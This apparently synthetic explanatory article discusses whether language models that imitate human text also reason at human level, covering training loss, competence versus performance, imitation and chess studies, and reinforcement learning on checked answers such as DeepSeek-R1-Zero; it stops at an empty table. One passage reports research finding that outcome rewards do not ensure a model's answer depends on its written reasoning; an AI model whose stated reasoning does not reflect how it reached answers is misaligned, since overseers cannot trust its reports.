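# Human-like text and human-level reasoning in language models, and what it means for a system to perform a role

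## Two meanings of "human-level" and two meanings of "performing a role"

A large language model is a computer program, built on a neural network, that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models learn from very large collections of human writing, and their output often reads as though a person had written it. Many of them also solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, sometimes as well as professionals. Both abilities are called "human-level", but they are different. A model can produce text that reads like a person's but is entirely wrong, or a correct solution that looks unlike anything a person would write. "Performing a role" also has two meanings, since an actor performs the role of a doctor by imitating one, while a doctor performs it by treating patients.

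### How a model produces text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Reheated", for example, might split into "re", "heat" and "ed". In next-token prediction, the model receives existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "She put the kettle" it might give "on" 80 percent, "back" 6 percent, and tiny amounts to thousands of others. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real one would have received a higher probability. This stage is commonly called "pretraining", the term used in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). The adjustment happens tens of trillions of times, according to *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

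The program produces new text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. With the kettle sentence, it would draw "on" about four times in five, and when it did, it would next run the model on "She put the kettle on".

A base model has had only this training. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Post-training is any later training. Some of it turns the base model into an assistant, which answers the same question with "Lima" in the voice of a steady, helpful character, or persona. Some of it improves problem solving. In training on checked answers, a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if a checker finds the final answer correct.

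A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. The model samples these steps the same way it samples any other text, and each step becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the 340 is already in the input when the model adds 68 to it.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that "it only predicts the next token" describes the process that shaped a model and leaves open what goes on inside it. People sometimes treat the phrase as a verdict on what a model can do. The essay compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. Similarly, the fact that training rewarded prediction doesn't imply that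 a model isn't reasoning. Whether any reasoning is good has to be judged from the model's results.

### Likeness and correct answers

Text imitation means producing text that resembles what people write. Evaluators measure it by comparing the output with human writing, as the judge does in Alan Turing's imitation game. Human-level reasoning means solving problems as well as a specified group of people does. Evaluators measure it by results, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs without crashing. The problems have to include new ones, because a system can answer an old problem correctly by reproducing a solution from its training text.

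In daily life, a person who explains something fluently usually has some grasp of it, so listeners treat fluent speech as a sign of thought. Mahowald and colleagues regard this inference as a fallacy when people apply it to machines. They also describe the opposite fallacy, concluding from a machine's poor reasoning that it must be a poor model of language. Their evidence that language and thought can be separate comes from people with global aphasia, a severe language impairment that usually follows a stroke or degenerative disease. These people may lose nearly all their words and still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. This shows that neither ability guarantees the other, but evidence from human brains doesn't settle how the abilities are arranged in a neural network.

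All four combinations are possible. Suppose the question is: "A kettle and a mug cost £23 together. The kettle costs £20 more than the mug. What does the mug cost?" The replies below are invented.

| | Human-like text | Text unlike a person's |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | "Ha, I nearly said £3. But then the kettle would be £23 on its own. So it's £1.50." | "m 1.5 k 21.5 sum 23 ok diff 20 ok ok ok m 1.5" |
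| **Incorrect reasoning** | "Easy, £3! Bit steep for a mug if you ask me." | "mug the kettle mug 20 of 23 is cost £460 mug mug" |

People often make the mistake in the £3 reply on puzzles of this form, by subtracting 20 from 23 and stopping there. A reader who had to pick out the human from the replies might well choose that one, partly because of the mistake. So a change that raises the score for likeness can lower the score for reasoning, and a developer who wants to improve both can't assume that work on one will improve the other.

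### Human-level compared with whom

"Human-level" means little unless we specify which humans. Suppose a program identifies skin conditions from photographs and gets 70 cases in 100 right, while untrained adults get 30, general practitioners get 70 and the best dermatologists get 95. The program is far better than untrained adults, level with general practitioners and well below the best dermatologists, and a headline writer could truthfully report any of these comparisons.

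Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, advises readers who meet a claim that AI has outperformed people to check which people. One of his examples is a comparison of ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians that took the physicians' answers from a Reddit forum, r/AskDocs. Doctors probably write differently to a stranger on a forum than to a patient in their clinic, so the comparison group has to be defined by circumstances as well as profession. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue more generally that accurate claims about an algorithm require measuring human performance as carefully as the algorithm's.

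A claim of human-level performance also needs to name the task. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and anyone who can do university mathematics can count the chairs in a room. Models don't follow this pattern. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes general-purpose models that excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. A model's human-level result in one subject is therefore weak evidence of its ability in another, much weaker than the same result would be for a person.

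### Playing a role and filling it

An actor who plays a surgeon in a film does the job well if the audience believes in the character. The actor needs a surgeon's vocabulary, calm voice and gestures, but the script supplies the diagnosis and the appendix is a prop. A working surgeon has to remove a real appendix without harming the patient, and her colleagues hold her to the standard they expect of anyone in that post. She can meet that standard even though she might not be convincing as a surgeon on film.

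Playing a role means producing the words and behaviour that fit a character, while filling a role means doing its work to the standard expected of people who hold it. The difference is so clear in the surgeon's case because the film set has no real patient, so nothing in the scene depends on whether the cut was in the right place.

An actor playing a chess grandmaster in a film ordinarily memorises moves chosen by a consultant. Suppose instead that the director seats a strong player across the board and tells the actor to improvise whatever a grandmaster would play. The actor now has to find good moves as well as imitate a grandmaster's manner, because the moves are part of the behaviour that has to fit the character. Someone who keeps finding good moves in unfamiliar positions against strong opposition is playing strong chess, even if the character's name, accent and tournament history are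 made up.

The actor could pass as a strong chess player without being one. Memorised openings would work for a while, a weak opponent might not punish mistakes, and an audience that knows no chess would accept almost any move made with enough confidence. Someone could also feed the actor excellent moves through a hidden earpiece, but the ability would then belong to that person. So playing a role requires the real ability only when the behaviour includes something another party can check and the situation is too new for a script to cover.

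Both cases have counterparts in text. A model that writes dialogue for a television surgeon is in the film actor's position and needs only a plausible diagnosis, while a model that has to supply the grandmaster's next move in a live game is in the improvising actor's position. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives a similar example from training, in which a transcript on the internet records a student questioning an old physics professor, who thinks in silence and then replies. To predict the reply, a model has to put high probability on what the professor actually said, and knowing how professors talk helps but isn't enough. The example shows what perfect prediction would require, and how close training comes to that is an empirical question.

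### Competence and performance

A single game would not settle whether the actor can play chess. Beginners sometimes find a brilliant move, and a sick grandmaster can lose to a much weaker player. Cognitive science distinguishes what a system is able to do, its competence, from what it does under particular conditions, its performance. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance is the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and slips keep performance from fully reflecting competence. Ordinary speech is full of false starts, for example, but nobody concludes from them that the speaker doesn't know the grammar.

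Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A baby who drops a favourite toy may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands. Firestone worries that people comparing themselves with machines forget that a mistake need not mean a lack of knowledge, and read every odd machine error as a sign of a deep difference. Machines also work under constraints. An image classifier, for instance, may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could answer in any words. He asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which account for the constraints on each side before anyone draws conclusions about ability.

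In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In their example, one student lacks the ability but passes by cheating, while another has the ability but fails because of nerves.

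The format of a question, a limit on the length of the answer, or the way the text splits into tokens can make a language model perform below its ability, as nerves can for a student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model that cannot reply in the form a test requires, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the other options. Lack of working space has the same effect. A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed when it can write a chain of thought first, just as a student who can't do a long calculation in her head may do it easily with pen and paper.

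Retrieving a stored answer is the equivalent of cheating. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds by looking up sums in a memorised table. It would get every sum in the table right and fail on all others, so its success would overstate its ability. They argue that a model with a general method for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way. That seems right for human-level reasoning, which is judged by results. Determining whether the model *thinks like* a person would also require examining its method.

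Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". On his view, a person who misunderstands a sentence can get it right with more time, but a model can't. Chain of thought has made that hard to defend, at least as a general claim, because it gives a model more time, and the same model can fail without it and succeed with it. The 2023 paper proposes treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its linguistic competence, and its responses to prompts as its performance. For example, one can ask a model whether "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the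 two sentences. Asking also tests the model's ability to judge grammar, which is an extra skill.

Katzir's position does guard against using "competence" to excuse any failure. Each excuse should be tested as a prediction. If the format was to blame, scores should rise when the format changes. If scores don't rise after the tester has removed every plausible obstacle, a lack of ability becomes the better explanation. The people in the comparison have to be judged by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone with this habit dismisses human errors as slips but counts each machine error as proof of incapacity.

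Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, would drop Chomsky's notion of competence altogether. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he defines language as everything that people say and write, and he regards a hidden "competence" behind the texts as an invention of linguists. The objection is strong if competence means an idealised grammar in the head that no observation could count against, but much weaker if it means the thinner notion that Millière and Rathkopf use. Competence in their sense concerns what a model would do under other conditions, such as with more working space or a different question format, and a tester can check this by providing those conditions.

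## What predicting human text teaches a model

### The training loss

Next-token prediction adjusts a model to lower a number that researchers call the loss. For each token in the training text, the training program takes p, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and calculates −log p. The loss is the average of these values over all N tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

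With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80 percent to "on" and 6 percent to "back" after "She put the kettle". The next token contributes −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, if it is "on", and 2.81 nats if it is "back". The contribution is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it becomes large as that probability approaches zero.

Some of the loss would remain however good the model became. Suppose people follow a certain phrase with "on" 80 percent of the time and "back" 20 percent of the time, and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. A model that gives exactly these probabilities still has an average loss of 0.50 nats at that point. A model that gives each word 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69. The extra 0.19 nats is the model's own error, and training can remove only that part. The same split holds for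 any text:

average loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's own error

In information theory, the first term is the entropy of the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation.

A model learns how often people make mistakes as well as how often they are right, so the loss rewards correct reasoning only where it helps to predict the text. Suppose 60 percent of the people who answer the kettle-and-mug puzzle on a forum write £3, and 40 percent write the correct £1.50. A model with no other clue about the writer gets its lowest loss by giving £3 a probability of 60 percent. In a mathematics textbook, nearly every answer is £1.50, so a model that can work out the puzzle has an advantage there.

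### Why form comes before substance

Suppose a worked solution is 40 tokens long and ends with 347 × 28 = 9,716. Four of its tokens, the digits of the answer, depend on the arithmetic. The other 36 are wording, punctuation and numbers copied from the question. A model that can't multiply might guess among the ten digits, giving each correct digit a probability of 0.1, while a model that can multiply might give each one 0.99. The improvement lowers the loss by log(0.99 / 0.1), or 2.29 nats, on each digit, and by about 9.2 nats on all four.

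That is a large reduction for one document, but the loss is an average over all the training text. If every document is 40 tokens long and one in 1,000 contains such a sum, the 9.2 nats are spread over 40,000 tokens, a reduction of about 0.0002 nats per token. Raising the probability of ordinary wording from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the loss by 0.47 nats per token, roughly 2,000 times as much.

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real imbalance. Early in training, a model lowers its loss most by getting better at predicting grammar, common phrases and the usual layout of a document. Once it predicts the wording about as well as possible, arithmetic makes up a larger share of the remaining error. When a model learns a pattern depends on both how often the pattern occurs and how hard it is to learn, and a rare pattern can be easier to learn than a common one.

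The example also shows why the average loss is a poor guide to ability. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1 writes the whole answer correctly once in 10,000 attempts, while one that gives each a probability of 0.99 succeeds 96 percent of the time. A developer looking only at the average loss would see it change by 0.0002 and could easily miss that the model had learned to multiply.

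### Small models that copied ChatGPT's style

In 2023 many developers hoped to bring small open models close to ChatGPT cheaply by training them on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online, and used next-token prediction to train models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on ChatGPT's responses. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

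ChatGPT's style had transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA, an open model from Meta, also used a list 13 percent of the time before imitation training and 81 percent of the time afterward. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list only 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improved on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

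The models trained on this broad collection did no better than before on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. The scores below are for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people might look up on Wikipedia. The narrow training used about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of that test.

| Model | No imitation training | Broad training | Narrow training |
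|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the fall after broad training may reflect performance rather than competence. The test required an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to reply in chatty paragraphs can know the answer and still fail. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational training conflicted with the tests. But that wouldn't explain why broad training failed to raise any of the scores. They attributed this to the amount of imitation data, which was perhaps a thousandth of what a model sees in pretraining and far too little to supply the knowledge that ChatGPT had and the small models lacked. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

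The narrow training worked better, but 6,000 questions can't have contained most of the facts in the test. They probably taught the models to find and state facts they had already learned in pretraining. The study is now old and tested only simple copying of ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from copying a stronger model's long chains of thought, a practice that became common later. It is still a clear case of models becoming more like ChatGPT without becoming more capable, and raters couldn't tell that ability hadn't improved.

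### Which documents a model draws on when it reasons

If a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, it would be useful to know which documents supply that ability. A model might answer a sum by recalling a page that already had the solution, or by using a method it learned from many pages about other sums. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

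The ideal experiment would remove one document from the training text, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how much less probable the model's answer became. Repeating this millions of times would be too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Roughly, the calculation finds the direction in which training on a document moves the model's parameters, then works out whether a small step in that direction makes the answer more or less probable. The researchers divided each score by the negative log probability of the whole answer to compare long answers with short ones.

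The researchers applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 5 million documents from the models' training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, writing out its steps for the mathematical ones. These were simple, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of the line between two points, or solving a linear equation.

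The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. They did find answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents that ranked below the top 500, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

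The influential documents tended to show a method instead. For the slope questions, many gave the formula or computer code that calculates slope. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

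This looks much more like the student who has learned a method for addition than the one who has memorised a table of sums. But Ruis and colleagues could search only a small part of the training text. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, which would make the influential documents inside it a misleading selection. The researchers thought this unlikely, because subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are common. They also checked whether the overlap came merely from the questions' similar wording. It mostly disappeared for questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, although some of the overlap did seem to come from the way the steps were laid out.

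Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later tested influence functions in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the text, and the other saw a version without sentences of a certain kind, such as those with "himself" or "herself", or those that stated a particular fact. When the full model learned something that its partner didn't, the removed sentences were the likely source, so influence functions should have given them high scores. On average the method found relevant sentences, but many of the high-scoring ones didn't contain the grammar or the fact in question. This makes any single "influential" document weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict the findings on reasoning, because the experiment covered only grammar and facts. The contrast between factual and mathematical questions is better supported because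 it rests on patterns across many documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes the same contrast in other tracing work, with support that looks like memorisation for knowledge and like generalisation for reasoning.

Researchers can also study what a model learns by changing its training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning abilities, and that different algorithms improved different abilities. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract sequences of this kind went on to learn more from ordinary language, code and mathematics. Such sequences contain no facts about the world and don't resemble anything people write to each other, so what the models gained from them wasn't skill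 in imitating text.

### Does learning from people cap a model at human level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. This is the best-known reply to a common argument that a model trained to match human writing cannot become better than the humans who wrote it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods that train machines on demonstrations, calls the question of how a mimic could outperform its expert a common point of confusion.

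His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. To write the line "3599, 59, 61", a person picks 59 and 61 and multiplies them. A model works from left to right, so it has to predict 59 from 3599, which means finding the factors. A computer can easily multiply even very large primes, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. The product determines the factors, so when the loss is split, all of the loss on them counts as the model's own error.

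Predicting a particular text can be much harder than producing one like it. For example, a hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters that is easy to compute but practically impossible to turn back into the original text. Suppose someone publishes a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The writer only had to run the function, and an imitator could make a realistic new pair the same way, by choosing any text and computing its hash. A model that had to predict each text on the list from its hash would need to reverse the function.

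Yudkowsky then argues that a person can make a slip without understanding slips, but predicting which slip they will make requires knowing them very well. An actress who could predict the slips could play the person, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself.

People spend hours or days writing some of the text that models train on, while a model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. If someone took an hour to compose a rap battle, a model that can find the rhymes immediately will have a lower loss on it. Other text reports events that its author never had to predict, such as the result of an experiment or the day's news. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a more recent post on an AI newsletter, gives the example of doctors recording what happens to patients with a disease that nobody understands. A bat farmer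 comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model that reliably predicted it would need something like a theory of the disease.

All these examples support the conclusion that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement, and the loss keeps falling, after a model reaches the ability of the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky went further, calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. He inferred that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do. Several commenters objected that the comparison is confused, because a human brain also predicts what its eyes and ears will receive next, and doing that perfectly would take as much knowledge as predicting the internet perfectly. To say that one task is harder, we have to specify how well each must be done. Otherwise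 we compare ordinary performance at being human with perfect performance at predicting text. In the discussion, Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower claim that the training task does not limit models to human ability, and his critics generally accepted it.

The more important objection is that a limited network can learn something very different from what its loss rewards. One commenter imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program trained on this game would most likely win a third of the time, as a random player would, so we couldn't judge its ability by the difficulty of perfect play. A language model also has limited parameters and training. If four digits in 40,000 tokens affect the loss so little, the factors of a huge number affect it even less, and training doesn't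 reward a network for failed attempts to find them.

Limits of this kind might even push a model towards human ways of thinking. Predicting a random mistake would take an enormous amount of knowledge about the writer. But some mistakes are systematic, like subtracting 20 from 23 in the kettle puzzle, and the easiest way to predict those may be to go through the same steps that led the person to them.

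Another reply was about where a model's useful thinking takes place. The model might understand a news event in its own way and use that understanding to predict the article. Or it might predict, step by step, how a person would reason about the event, and reach a sound conclusion because a person's steps tend to be sound. In the second case, the quality of human reasoning matters a great deal, at least until the model becomes much better than people. The loss alone doesn't determine which of these a given model does.

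Yudkowsky's argument shows that human text need not cap a model at human level, but it doesn't show how far any real model gets. A later reviewer of the post added that the question was already becoming academic by 2024, because developers were also using machine-written text and reinforcement learning. What prediction can do by itself still matters, and there is experimental evidence about it.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

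Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models on written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and results as text, without the rules, images of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to levels whose ratings the researchers had measured.

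The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 model. By either figure, the 1000 model played far better than anyone whose games it had learned from, since a player with a 450-point advantage should win most games easily.

This happened only when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how the program samples moves. At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves according to the model's probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it effectively raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the moves that were already likely. At temperatures close to zero, it nearly always picks the most probable move.

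Suppose three players each choose between a good move and a bad one. Each picks the good move 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the good move wins when all three choose it (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). The group therefore picks the good move 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any player alone. With five such players, the figure rises to 83.7 percent.

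Sampling at a low temperature from a model trained on many players works something like such a vote. Suppose that in certain positions each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10 percent of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move as often as the players do at a temperature of 1. It plays that move 73 percent of the time at 0.5 and practically always near zero.

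Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfectly trained model at a temperature of 1 has the average of the players' success rates, so it can't beat the best of them. In the experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the 1000 model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points for an average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

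Most positions after the opening occur only once in the records, so the vote can't literally be a count of earlier choices. The model has to generalise from similar positions, and it doesn't always succeed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess models that had seemed to follow the rules reliably, even under deliberate attempts to trick them into illegal moves. When the games began with random legal moves, unlike those in normal play, the same kind of test showed that the models hadn't learned the rules. So a model can outplay the players it learned from in familiar kinds of positions without fully understanding the game.

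Voting also fails when the voters share a mistake. If 60 percent of people write £3 for the kettle puzzle, a model at a temperature of 1 is right 40 percent of the time, and a model at a temperature near zero is always wrong. If three independent voters choose between two answers and each is right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

Something similar may explain why the 1500 model didn't improve on its players. The paper suggests that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Stronger players would then lack knowledge that others with similar ratings also lack. The researchers found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, though they could measure it only in positions that came up often. They also point out that removing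 errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Combining what different people know

A crowd can outdo its members in ways other than voting. If one member is a lawyer and another a cryptographer, each can answer the questions in their own field. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the chess work with this idea. It calls the removal of individual errors "skill denoising" and adds "skill selection", in which the model follows whoever knows the subject, and "skill generalization", in which the model combines pieces of knowledge that no one person has all of.

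Selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose the lawyer is right about law 90 percent of the time and about cryptography 10 percent of the time, and the cryptographer is the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each would score 50 percent. Now suppose the lawyer writes 90 percent of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90 percent of the text about cryptography. A model that matches this text would be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of the time on law, and equally often on cryptography. It would beat both experts without any change in temperature. If both wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 50 percent too. Abreu and colleagues prove more generally that a model can beat both of two experts only if, on the whole, each is more likely to have written the text on the questions they answer better.

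The experiment used an invented world so that the models couldn't already know the answers. Its facts came from a network based on Wikidata, with the names replaced by fictional ones. Simulated experts each believed some true claims and some false ones, and the models trained on short paragraphs by these experts.

In the denoising tests, every expert had the right answer for only 20 percent of the facts. With 100 experts whose errors were random, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80 percent of the time. The right answer could be the most common one without a majority because the errors were spread over many different wrong answers. In the selection tests, each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. The model's accuracy was still close to perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew, but it fell as they wrote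 more about what they didn't know.

Generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows that Ines Marl composed a certain song, and another knows that Ines Marl was born in Torvik, but neither knows both facts. Neither can answer the two-step question of where the song's composer was born. The models in this test learned almost all the single facts and also saw 80,000 examples of two-step questions that individual experts could answer. On two-step questions that no expert could answer, the models were right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guesses based on which names tend to occur together. Stating the single facts in more varied wording raised the models' accuracy to 37 percent.

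When the model wrote a chain of thought, its accuracy rose to over 60 percent. Writing down "Ines Marl" splits a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. Combining facts in this way can take a model well beyond what any one person knows, which explains why written steps are so useful when the necessary facts are in different places in the training text.

Real training text is less tidy than the invented world, because people write outside their field, often confidently, and the text doesn't always reveal who they are. *REALM* (2026) addresses this problem in later training, where people write or label examples for a model. It points out that treating them all as equally expert makes the resulting model worse. Instead, it records who supplied each example and estimates each person's expertise from the data, without separate quality ratings. The method treats each label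 as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, so the model would presumably still learn a misconception that most of those people share. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) likewise studies how to learn from an expert whose demonstrations contain errors, and counts the typos and inconsistencies in human text among them.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery. In their experiments, somebody always knew each piece of the answer, even if nobody knew all of it. But none of the doctors with the new disease knows any part of the theory that would predict the fever. A model that worked out such a theory from their notes would have found something real that had left traces in the text but that no writer had understood.

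## How training on checked answers changes reasoning and text

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching people's mistakes, such as the £3 answer to the kettle-and-mug puzzle. Training on checked answers rewards only the correct answer, £1.50, however rarely people write it. People don't have to write solutions for the model to copy, but they still have to supply the correct answer or another way to check the model's answer.

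### One step of training

The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Earlier methods used a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on a problem. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. The result is a number called the advantage:

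advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the other six less likely.

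If only 1 answer in 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all 8 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. When a correct solution includes a mistake that the model later corrected, training makes that mistake more likely too. This should matter less over thousands of problems, because helpful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

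The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a page of strange abbreviations can earn more than a clear explanation. The model still writes more or less like a person because it started as a base model that did, and because training usually penalizes it for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The reward also doesn't depend on how the steps relate to the answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding outcomes alone doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the written reasoning.

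### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely with this procedure, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in Nature. The developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. It was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between two markers, but not for the content of that reasoning.

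The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7 percent. The developers removed text that matched test questions from the training data, but they acknowledge that reworded copies could have remained. R1-Zero also scored 88.1 percent on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so memorization is a less likely explanation for that result.

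R1-Zero's text also changed. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. One intermediate version interrupted its work on an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", which sounds very much like a person. But the chains of thought also became hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward in either language or a mix of the two. R1-Zero got much better at mathematics, but much of its writing became less like what a person would write for a reader.

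### Making the reasoning readable

DeepSeek wanted a version that people would like using, so its developers collected correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, and annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The developers then trained a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of the rewritten solutions.

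The developers then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The resulting model produced most of the 800,000 examples used for further training. About 200,000 of the examples were unrelated to reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded both answers that were checked as correct and responses that users would probably prefer.

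The scores below are percentages. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model, here GPT-4 Turbo, prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
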